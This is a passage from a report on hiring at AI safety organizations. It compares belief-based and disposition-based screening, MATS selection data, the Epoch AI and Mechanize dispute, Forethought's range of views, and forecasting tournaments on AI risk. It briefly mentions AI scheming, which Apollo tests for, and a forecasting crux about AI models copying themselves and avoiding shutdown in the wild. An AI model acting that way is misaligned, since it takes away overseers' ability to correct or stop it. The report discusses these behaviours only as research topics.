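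Coefficient Giving asks for more in individual jobs. Its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, from a hiring round that closed in November, sought people who were committed to their team's goals and, ideally, familiar with AI safety. One of the jobs was on a team whose projects would be useful if AGI arrives soon. Someone who thinks early AGI is unlikely could still do that job well, because the projects only need to be worth doing in case it happens. Another job might involve writing a memo on how much the division is betting on short timelines and how it could bet more or less on them, and someone who can't imagine being wrong about timelines would write that memo poorly.

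GovAI, an AI policy think tank, looks for similar qualities in its fellows. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists criteria including openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in using one's career to contribute to AI governance. GovAI also values even-handed research. It doesn't require applicants to accept any threat model, although its purpose of helping decision-makers through "the transition to a world with advanced AI" presupposes that such a transition is happening.

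GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* adds a commitment to intellectual diversity and bipartisanship. This probably makes it easier to disagree in general, but political diversity doesn't guarantee disagreement about AI, since a Republican and a Democrat can share the same estimate of the risk. Both fellowships last only three months, so GovAI can take chances that an employer offering a permanent job might not.

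The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body. Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes the people who thrive there as "mission-first owners" and as pragmatists who drop work that doesn't affect decisions, without naming a belief about AI risk. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 posting for its Model Transparency team, requires research scientists to read research critically, identify flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". This is partly a disposition to question claims, but the last requirement is one-sided because a safety claim usually asserts that a system is safe. Someone who is excellent at finding holes in a company's reassurances may still miss them in an alarming paper.

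### Apollo Research names both

Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. Apollo's *We’re hiring* asks for an authentic motivation to work on AI safety, including on scheming and loss of control, and for people who stay open to alternative explanations and avoid "overfitting to a preferred conclusion". *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an Apollo posting from 2025, says applicants should be able to identify and test other explanations for a finding so that they don't overinterpret their results.

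These requirements make sense together. People who worry about scheming are more willing to spend years looking for it, but they may also be quicker to see it in innocent behavior. If a model gives its testers a false answer, someone has to check whether it misunderstood the question before concluding that it lied. Farida, who doubts that scheming will achieve much, might be good at checking this, but Apollo might not see her motivation as authentic.

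### Organizations that name neither

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. Its *Careers* page describes its work on loss of control and lists the stages of its hiring process, but doesn't name any belief or disposition that applicants should have. Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, asks for communication skills and a deep interest in AI safety and in mitigating potential risks. For technical jobs, it also asks for experience in machine learning and software.

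Other employers use terms that are too general to classify. The nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, wanted a "mission-aligned" person for the operations job advertised in *People Operations Generalist*. Ryan Kidd of MATS, however, thinks that many jobs in human resources, finance and law don't require deep mission alignment, and that it matters much more for leaders and people who work independently. His view fits the argument about goals that are hard to measure.

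The hiring managers BlueDot spoke to wanted mission alignment partly as a substitute for experience. Few people have worked in AI safety for five years, so employers look for applicants with a strong record in another field and evidence that they care about AI safety. But BlueDot merged its conversations into composite profiles, so readers can't tell how many managers wanted each quality. BlueDot also promotes its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, which gives it an interest in reporting that employers want such signals.

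| Criteria name | Organization | What it asks for | Stage most likely to show how applicants reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conclusion | Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | Belief that AGI might come soon, with potentially existential risks | Screening interview, then about four more interviews |
| A conclusion | Anthropic | Recognition of unprecedented risks and benefits, in its values for staff | Interviews |
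| A conclusion | OpenAI (misalignment research) | Support for building safe AGI | None listed |
| A conclusion | MIRI | Deep concern about existential risk | Eight-week fellowship |
| A conclusion | MATS | A ranking of AI risks that matches its own (summer 2026) | Research-taste test, mentor interviews |
| Both | Apollo Research | Motivation to work on scheming and loss of control; openness to other explanations | Take-home task, role-specific interviews |
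| Dispositions | Coefficient Giving | Calibration and openness | Paid work tests, interviews |
| Dispositions | GovAI | Intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty | Paid work test, interview |
| Dispositions | UK AISI (one research posting) | Ability to find flaws in arguments and safety claims | Research interview |
| Neither | METR | No belief or disposition | Work trial of about two days |
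| Neither | Redwood Research | General interest in AI safety | None listed |

MATS is the only one of these organizations with public results on how its criteria performed. It also gives the weights in its main score, while the recruitment pages of the other ten include no scoring guide.

### Which stages could detect a disposition

Listing a trait as a hiring criterion achieves little unless some stage of the process can detect it. A CV shows what people have done, but seldom how sure they were or when they changed their minds. Google DeepMind's team says motivation is also especially hard to judge from a CV, so it encourages applicants to add a two-paragraph note on why they would fit and why they want the job. It asks for real reasons in blunt language. Such a note could help distinguish Owen from Ruth, if Owen wrote it without help.

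Work tests give employers more evidence of how applicants reason. Coefficient Giving usually sets one or two, such as reading some materials and using them to build a cost-effectiveness model. A good grader could see whether an applicant had separated facts from guesses and noticed which assumption mattered most. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), recruiting lead Phil Zealley explains that staff grade the tests without knowing who took them and that the tests allow a range of answers. Anonymous grading stops graders from favoring people they know, but they can still favor conclusions they like, because the answers include the applicant's conclusions.

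GovAI starts with a written application, then gives selected applicants an automated test of abstract reasoning that takes about 20 minutes. Someone can be very good at abstract reasoning and still be dogmatic, so intellectual honesty is more likely to show in the paid work test, the interview or the references. A former manager may know whether an applicant admits mistakes, which is hard for an interviewer to learn in an hour.

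Apollo gives applicants a take-home task of up to two and a half hours, typically followed by three interviews based on real work. These could easily show whether someone looks for alternative explanations. But Apollo specifies stages only for assessing mission alignment, which it does in the first call and again in a final interview with its leadership. An applicant could therefore reason very well in the task and work-based interviews and still be rejected at the end for lacking the right motivation.

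METR does not name a disposition it looks for, but it may be better placed than most to observe one because its in-person work trial typically lasts about two days. That is long enough for an applicant to make a mistake, hear an objection and respond to it. MIRI has more time, since it can observe its fellows for eight weeks.

None of these organizations describes asking applicants for a series of forecasts and checking how many came true, which is the direct way to measure calibration. None describes giving applicants new evidence partway through a task to see how much they revise their answers. Interviewers may do either of these things informally.

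### What MATS found

MATS analyzed its selection process in May 2026 to help design its next round. About 2,200 people had applied for the summer program. Language models screened and scored the applications, and mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted to work with.

Mentors were more likely to rank applicants who agreed more with MATS's ordering of AI risks. They ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most, compared with 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. If one picks a ranked and an unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has the higher agreement score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, the number of kinds of AI safety experience that applicants reported was barely better than chance, at 52.5%.

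MATS concluded that the question was an effective screen that took little effort, and that it was worth keeping. But in the same data, mentors ranked roughly 190 applicants, and about 40 of them came from the two-fifths of the pool with the lowest agreement scores. Rejecting everyone in that group would have excluded about one in five of the applicants the mentors wanted.

MATS may also learn little new from the agreement score. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* analyzed 791 applicants in the program's empirical research track who had reached the mentors' stage. MATS already had a main score for them, based on research, technical and soft skills. Adding agreement about risks improved the prediction only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

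A more basic problem is that a ranking shows only that a mentor wanted the applicant. Mentors may prefer people who share their priorities, in which case agreement would predict ranking even if it had nothing to do with research quality. MATS (2026) reports a similar pattern with a coding test, whose scores predicted who got into three earlier cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. The correlation is weak partly because fellows differ less from one another than applicants do, but MATS still recommends relying less on the test. MATS had no performance ratings yet for the summer 2026 fellows, so nobody could check whether those who agreed about the risks did better work.

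Older data suggest that applications don't predict performance well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Application information, which in two cohorts included a score for AI safety motivation, together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. No single item was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

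The ratings are also a poor guide to commitment. Mentors rated fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that these ratings rose and fell together, and that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments will probably also rate the fellow as mission-aligned. If job interviewers do the same, their ratings of motivation may mostly reflect how impressed they were overall.

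MATS also tried something closer to a disposition screen, a "research taste" test in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations and 12% of those who fell below them. The results had almost no correlation with MATS's main score, so the test measured something different, though good research taste is not the same as openness to updating. The test was also vulnerable to cheating, since the 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged about the same score as the best group.

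For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has introduced a 20-minute reasoning test that includes probability. The test may favor people who can apply Bayes' rule to a puzzle, which is easier than applying it to their own opinions. Applicants also write two long answers. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for the autumn 2026 round describes two essays about past work and how the applicant thinks about AI safety. Graders can use such essays to screen for good arguments or for the expected conclusion, and Farida has a chance only if they reward good arguments.

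### Stated criteria and actual decisions

Published criteria affect who applies as well as whom an organization chooses. *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, a recruitment post from December 2025, reports that people had said in interviews that they applied because of how Apollo described its culture. Someone who reads that a team is "bought into" existential risk, and doesn't share that view, may never apply. If no doubters apply, the team would employ only believers without rejecting anyone for their views, and its hiring records would show no sign of a belief screen.

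An organization whose stated criteria include no beliefs about AI risk may still select for them. METR might ask about AI risk in its behavioral interviews, or it might attract only people who already worry about loss of control. Other organizations' selection choices may also affect who applies. Redwood directs people who want a fellowship to programs including MATS, and AISI's Model Transparency team counts MATS training as a useful signal. About three-quarters of MATS fellows from before 2026 now work in the field. If MATS favors people who agree with how it ranks risks, employers who ask nothing about beliefs will still receive fewer applications from people who disagree.

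References can have a similar effect. MATS found that references from AI safety organizations were the type most strongly associated with selection, and it recommends pointing them out to mentors. Such a reference may be good evidence of ability, but it is also easier to get for applicants who already work among people who share the field's views.

A disposition that an organization says it looks for may also have no influence on whom it hires. Coefficient Giving could sincerely want calibration and still prefer, without noticing, applicants whose uncertainty resembles its own. Outsiders can rarely check whether this happens. AISI is part of the civil service, whose regulator oversees fair and open competition for government jobs. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a safeguard under which all exceptions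 approved for senior appointments are made public, but a list of exceptions doesn't explain why one applicant was chosen over another.

UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* says recruiters may also use AI tools to help prioritize applications against the published criteria, although people make every decision. The exact wording of a criterion could therefore matter more than it does when a busy manager skims the applications. But the wording doesn't show what happens when a strong applicant disagrees with the people doing the hiring. Seeing that requires looking at whom organizations hired and what they disagreed about, which is possible to some extent for Epoch AI and Forethought.

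## Epoch AI and Forethought as cases of hiring across disagreement

Epoch AI and Forethought both say they value disagreement among their staff. At Epoch, people who doubted the usual arguments about AI risk left to start a company that many people in AI safety consider harmful. Several staff at Forethought, which looks for flexible thinkers, say their colleagues' views are still too similar.

### Epoch's purpose and its range of views

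Seven people founded Epoch in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and forecast when and how AI would become "transformative", changing society as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch about $9 million, by one commenter's count. Epoch also raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk.

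This purpose doesn't commit anyone to a view about how dangerous AI is. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and co-founder, wants its work to be useful to people whatever they believe. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read accounts of how AI might soon transform the world, rely heavily on Epoch's research, though Sevilla disagrees with both.

In April 2025 Sevilla wrote that Epoch's staff held a range of views, which he considered important for working out what will happen. He had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and he became more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he changed his mind often and it took time to announce every update. Screening for beliefs in 2022 couldn't have detected a change that came later, and screening for disposition is supposed to favor people who are willing to change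 their minds.

Sevilla's estimates also show how little an employer can learn from one probability. He put the chance that AI turns out to be bad for humans overall at 15%. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he did worry about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence. He still favored faster AI development, so that people alive today, including his older relatives, could benefit from it. He wrote that he would refuse to wait 100 years for AI even if waiting cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. If waiting cut the risk a hundredfold, he would seriously consider it. (He didn't think anyone actually faces this choice.)

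An employer that required applicants to put the chance of a bad outcome at 10% or more would therefore accept Sevilla and reject Farida, who says 1% and wants to spend her career making AI safer. Much of the disagreement between Sevilla and his critics is about how much weight to give people alive today compared with future generations. Asking for a probability wouldn't reveal that difference in values.

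### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, another of Epoch's founders, announced a startup called Mechanize with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, both former Epoch researchers. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, reports that the company wants to "enable the full automation of the economy". It described its potential market as the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. Its product is simulated workplaces where AI agents practice tasks and learn from how well they do.

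Barnett had already left Epoch by then, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Epoch shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some people took as an endorsement. Dyos reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

Many people treated this as a failure of hiring. That criticism fits Barnett and Erdil better than Besiroglu, who helped found Epoch and so would have had a say in any hiring policy meant to keep out people like him. But by one defender's account, Barnett had argued publicly and at length against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Epoch and its funders could have learned his views by reading what he wrote.

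### What the critics objected to

Chris Leong, who writes about AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the founders had damaged something many people rely on. A forecasting group needs staff with varied views to counter bias, and outsiders who will talk to it freely. Both are harder to find if people expect the less worried staff to use what they learn to profit from speeding up AI. Leong also predicted that Epoch would have more trouble raising money.

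Other critics went further and accused the founders of taking money meant for AI safety and using the results for the opposite purpose. One of them accepted Leong's correction that Epoch's funders had wanted to understand AI progress without accidentally speeding it up, not to slow it down. Barnett denied the accusation. He wrote that Mechanize had its own funding and did not plan to "meaningfully" use benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. Leong thought "meaningfully" left too much room for interpretation. Barnett replied that nobody had produced any evidence against him.

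The critic who accepted Leong's correction still thought that Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had probably influenced his decision to start a company. It probably had, but nobody who has spent years studying what AI can do can set that knowledge aside when choosing their next job. Epoch also publishes much of its work, so people outside Epoch can use a lot of the same knowledge to start companies.

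Barnett rejected the idea that past donations oblige him to follow the donors' wishes indefinitely. One commenter answered that the criticism doesn't depend on a permanent obligation, because many people disapprove when someone accepts one side's support and soon goes to work for the other, even if they would see nothing wrong with it ten years later. But this commenter wasn't convinced that the norm applied to Epoch and probably wouldn't have blamed Barnett. A lot depends on what Epoch told its donors and what they asked. Donors who cared about staff members' views on AI risk could have asked about them before giving.

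Another complaint was about incentives. One commenter worried that people who are optimistic about AI can easily find ways to make money that depend on them staying optimistic. This is a problem for disposition screens, because someone who is open to evidence when they apply may become less open once they own part of a company that needs AI to be safe. (People whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous have a similar problem, though usually with less money at stake.)

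### How others defended the founders

One defense of the founders is that they sincerely believed they were doing good. Barnett argued that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. Critics can argue that he is wrong, but being wrong about AI isn't a betrayal. Some defenders suspected that critics really objected to which side the founders had taken, since leaving to slow AI down would hardly have caused the same outrage.

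Because the founders were sincere, screening for honesty wouldn't have kept them out of Epoch. But their sincerity doesn't show that Epoch should have employed them, because an employer that wants to prevent a particular harm has reason to care whether its staff will cause it, however good their intentions.

The other defense is that if a forecasting group hires only people who expect AGI soon, its forecasts will just reflect that belief. One commenter in Leong's discussion noted that one of Mechanize's founders thought AGI was 30 to 40 years away. A forecasting group needs to hear the case for a timeline that long, even if it ends up rejecting it.

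Leong replied that the original criticism hadn't proposed hiring only people with short timelines. Another commenter pointed out that someone can expect AGI to arrive late, or be very unsure when it will arrive, and still not want to speed it up. An employer could therefore turn away people who want to accelerate AI and still have staff with a wide range of views about timelines. Doing so would narrow the range of views about risk more, because people who think the risk is low have the least reason to oppose acceleration.

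### Varied beliefs with limits on conduct

Leong favored a compromise in which staff can disagree about AI but agree on what they won't do. Leong asked ChatGPT to write out a fuller version and endorsed the result. In it, an employer hires people with different views on timelines and economic effects if they argue in good faith, then uses social norms, incentives and possibly contracts to rule out serious conflicts of interest, such as leaving to found a company that speeds up AI. The proposal's analogy is to journalists, who disagree about politics but agree not to take bribes from the people they cover.

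The comparison has a weakness. Journalists of any party can accept that bribes corrupt reporting, so the rule doesn't drive away people with particular politics. Epoch's staff, however, disagreed about whether founding an AI company is harmful. A critic of the proposal argued that a weak norm wouldn't prevent such companies, and that the field already had a weak one, as the reaction to Mechanize showed. A norm strong enough to work would put off the nonconformists the employer was trying to attract. The ChatGPT version concedes that those willing to accept the limits may mostly be people who already worry about AI.

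This problem is more serious for some limits than for others. A rule against taking confidential data would put off few honest applicants, but if Barnett's account is right, Mechanize's founders would have complied with it and still started the company. A rule about outside interests could require staff to disclose a planned company and step back from related work. It would have applied to Besiroglu and Erdil during their last month, and an employer can enforce it while they still work there. This rule doesn't require anyone to agree about AI, but it wouldn't have stopped Mechanize. Only a ban on founding such a company after leaving could have stopped it, but that ban would be hard to enforce, and Barnett would have had good reason to refuse it.

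Epoch already had a way to limit harm from its publications. Staff announced what they intended to publish so that colleagues could object. Around the time of Epoch's launch, one staff member recalled three in-depth conversations about particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. But Epoch had also dropped a project or removed information at least three times, for example to avoid drawing attention to a topic. People with mixed views can evidently agree to some caution about what their employer releases, though they may find it much harder to agree on what each of them may do afterwards.

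An employer can also ask applicants about their plans. One commenter argued that applicants have every right to say they may use what they learn to start an AI company, and that the employer can then decline to hire them. Applicants may later change their plans, and their answers don't bind them, but an employer would still learn more about the risk it wants to avoid than it would by asking about timelines.

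### Mechanize's turn to software

Mechanize later decided to start by automating software engineering, which Leong called even more irresponsible. The obvious worry is that AI that writes software well can help build better AI. Barnett replied that a "software singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself through software alone, was unlikely. He thought the main gain would come from software engineering's large and growing share of white-collar wages.

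Barnett added that even if he expected a software singularity, he wouldn't think the work was bad in expectation, because he believes accelerating AI is probably good. If so, an employer that screened him on that forecast would have been asking about a belief that might not have affected his decision.

### Forethought's criteria

Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how society can prepare for rapid technological change driven by AI. It had nine people in late 2025, six of them researchers. Its careers page at the time said that it celebrates disagreement, has no house views, and leaves staff free to publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with. Researchers can pursue their own agendas, including showing where Forethought's existing work is mistaken, as long as they focus on helping society through the transition to a world with superintelligence.

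That condition rests on some assumptions. The same page describes Forethought's mission as helping to prepare for the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress that might begin once AI systems can improve AI. Forethought has no official estimate of how likely this is, but it would have little reason to exist if its staff thought the idea was absurd.

Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, wrote a personal account of the job to go with the official advertisement. She said applicants didn't need particular credentials. She wanted people who can notice that they are confused without becoming paralyzed, and who will try out a new conceptual model, improve it, and drop it if it doesn't help. She also wanted them to be willing to entertain strange ideas, with healthy skepticism. These traits are close to openness to updating, but they cover more than probabilities. Ruth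 and Farida disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, but both accept that this is a sensible way to describe the danger, whereas Vaintrob wants colleagues who might question the description.

### How staff describe their own range of views

Vaintrob thought the team's range of worldviews was too narrow, and understood that broadening it was one goal of the hiring round. A research fellow who joined about six weeks earlier worried that Forethought was a bit of an echo chamber whose members held unusual and highly correlated views of the future. Another researcher also described the team's views as fairly correlated.

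William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and works at Forethought, emphasized the disagreements among its staff instead. He didn't want people to think they had to share his worldview to join. He said staff disagreed about the risk of AI takeover, pauses in AI development, rights for AI systems and whether there are objective moral truths, among other things. His account and his colleagues' may both be right, because people can disagree about each of these questions while all assuming that superintelligence is coming.

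Forethought staff disagreed about why their views were similar. Vaintrob thought most of Forethought's work builds on conceptual models based partly on deference to a narrow group of AI safety thinkers. A colleague agreed that most of the team had views similar to those thinkers' but didn't think deference was the main reason. Agreement is weaker evidence when people take their views from the same few thinkers.

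Vaintrob also said that although nobody told her which projects to choose, she felt drawn to ones she thought her colleagues would approve of, even when she wasn't sure she endorsed them. She suspected that the field's ordinary way of talking about "alignment" or "an AI" brings in assumptions that Forethought's work shouldn't always rely on. These resemble the "mute" assumptions that worried Cremer, although here someone inside the group had noticed them.

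### Whether someone who rejects an intelligence explosion would fit

Vaintrob's account led to a discussion about how much disagreement would be useful at Forethought. One commenter, writing from an outsider's perspective, thought it would be frustrating and unproductive to hire people who see AI as a "normal technology". On that view, AI's effects depend mostly on how people deploy it, which gives society time to respond. The commenter suggested inviting such people for a week or so to find out where they disagree. Permanent colleagues, in the commenter's view, could differ about timelines and threat models but should agree on some basics, such as that superintelligence is possible and likely to arrive this century.

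Vaintrob agreed that it would be frustrating to keep reopening foundational questions, but she wanted some of the team's disagreements to go deeper than timelines. She was less keen on people who would arrive committed to a worldview and not intend to update it. She thought projects that assumed AI won't change the world much were out of scope, but that someone who held this view could still fit if they treated their work as a bet on the chance that they were wrong. If the view was correct, she thought Forethought should be able to discover this and change its mission.

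Another participant disagreed that such projects were out of scope. Someone who expects little from AI might, for example, work on space governance, or write up their reasons and respond to counterarguments. In a further comment, someone pointed out that people who call AI a normal technology don't necessarily expect little change from it, because their claim is about how change happens.

The most direct answer came from a participant whose shortlist of people they would be very excited to see at Forethought included someone who doesn't believe at all that AI will cause an intelligence explosion or explosive economic growth. This participant cared most about whether a person and the team would achieve much more together than apart. They expected a poor fit with some other groups, such as academics who focus on publishing in journals. The shortlist reflects only one participant's view, and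 being on it is not the same as being hired.

Attracting people who disagree may be harder than deciding to accept them. One researcher's first choice was someone who understands AI deeply and thinks Forethought is partly wrong, or much less good than it could be, but the researcher agreed with Vaintrob that people who think badly of Forethought probably wouldn't apply, get hired or enjoy the job. Forethought offered up to £10,000 for referring a successful candidate. Referrals can reach people who wouldn't have seen the advertisement, but people tend to refer those they know, who may well think as they do.

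### What two cases can establish

Epoch's record shows that a group with mixed views can do work that people on several sides use, and that some of its staff may later do things its supporters strongly oppose. It can't show that people who doubt AI risk are more likely to do such things than people who believe in it. To find that out, someone would have to follow many employees of both kinds and compare how many went on to accelerate AI.

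The case against hiring doubters looks weaker after even an informal comparison. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI risk and still left OpenAI to build AI. Sevilla grew more skeptical of the risk and stayed at Epoch, although he said he'd had opportunities to join major AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's seven founders, went into safety testing and co-founded Apollo Research. These examples don't establish a rate either, and people remember them because something notable happened.

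The three departures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil left to found the same company, so their departures are closer to one event than to three independent choices. A critic who wants to estimate how often doubters leave to speed up AI therefore has roughly one case, and noticed it because of how it turned out.

The evidence from Forethought is a few people's impressions of a very small team. It suggests that asking for openness isn't enough to produce a wide range of views, at least when the organization's mission depends on taking one forecast seriously. But these impressions can't show how much of the narrowness comes from hiring and how much comes from who applies or how colleagues influence one another. The range of views at Forethought might have been even narrower without its stated criteria.

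Neither case tests whether varied views lead to better work. Sevilla believes such views help Epoch predict what will happen. To test this, someone would need to give the same questions to Epoch and to a group whose members agree about AI, then compare how accurate their forecasts were.

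## Whether accurate forecasters agree about AI risk

If everyone who reasons well reached the same conclusion about AI risk, belief screens and disposition screens would select mostly the same people, and an employer could fairly treat Farida's 1% as a sign that she had made a mistake in her reasoning. One way to find out is to ask people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has done this several times since 2022.

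### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, usually about events less than two years away. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other possible causes of disaster. Participants made forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then worked in teams, where they could criticize one another's reasoning.

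Because it could not wait until 2100 to reward participants for accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute tried paying bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to help the two groups converge on good predictions. The groups did not converge on most risks.

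| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts in the first two rows specialized in AI. They thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and in percentage points the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

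The belief screen that Farida failed required applicants to put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2050 at 10% or higher. At least half of the superforecasters would have failed it too, since their median estimate for any kind of AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2%. Many of the AI experts probably would have failed as well, because their 12% estimate also ran to 2100 and included deliberate misuse.

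The experts' median partly reflects who took part. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. The experts who stayed may already have been unusually worried about extinction. Alexander suspected a different problem with the superforecasters. Many of them might never have encountered the arguments about AI before, and they had only a couple of months to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

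The format may also have made it hard to change anyone's mind. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but doubted they had ever done so in a comment thread.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

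On AI, though, both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
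| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four are signs of the same thing, that language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are not much stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI than one of them would be. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

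The experts may also have done better on the AI questions because they expected technology in general to move fast, which would have made them less accurate on the climate questions. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more.

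None of this settles who is right about the danger, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still expect people to manage it. The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero for AI and for the other risks. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score and would hide a modest relationship. Still, an employer couldn't use this data to work out the right estimate from the best forecasters' answers.

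### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up, run in April and May 2023, that tested whether the two sides would agree if they talked properly. The researchers recruited eleven "skeptics", who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Coefficient Giving, which funded the project.

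For eight weeks, the participants read, forecast and argued on a forum. Every two weeks, each had a one-on-one call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

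Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected.

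Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence of how common such disagreements are. But there were good forecasters on both sides, since the concerned group also included several people with strong public records on short-range questions. They stayed on their sides after weeks of trying to understand each other.

The skeptics didn't dismiss AI risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another said policy should be the same whether the chance that most of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. Some of them may sound like Farida, but an employer that required an estimate above 0.1% would have turned away at least six of the eleven, whose initial estimates were 0.1% or below. Their answers also depended heavily on the question's wording. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five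 years, the median skeptic said 1%.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the skeptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. They also gave similar chances (30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned) that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the following centuries. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Most people in both groups would therefore pass a belief screen that asked whether AI could one day do terrible harm, but a screen that asked about harm by 2050 would split them.

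### What would change their minds

The participants looked for *cruxes*, which in this project were questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most on average. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild.

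The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of about 23 percentage points by only about one point on average. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates after a reassuring answer. An alarming answer could widen the gap in percentage points, as it could between Ruth and Farida.

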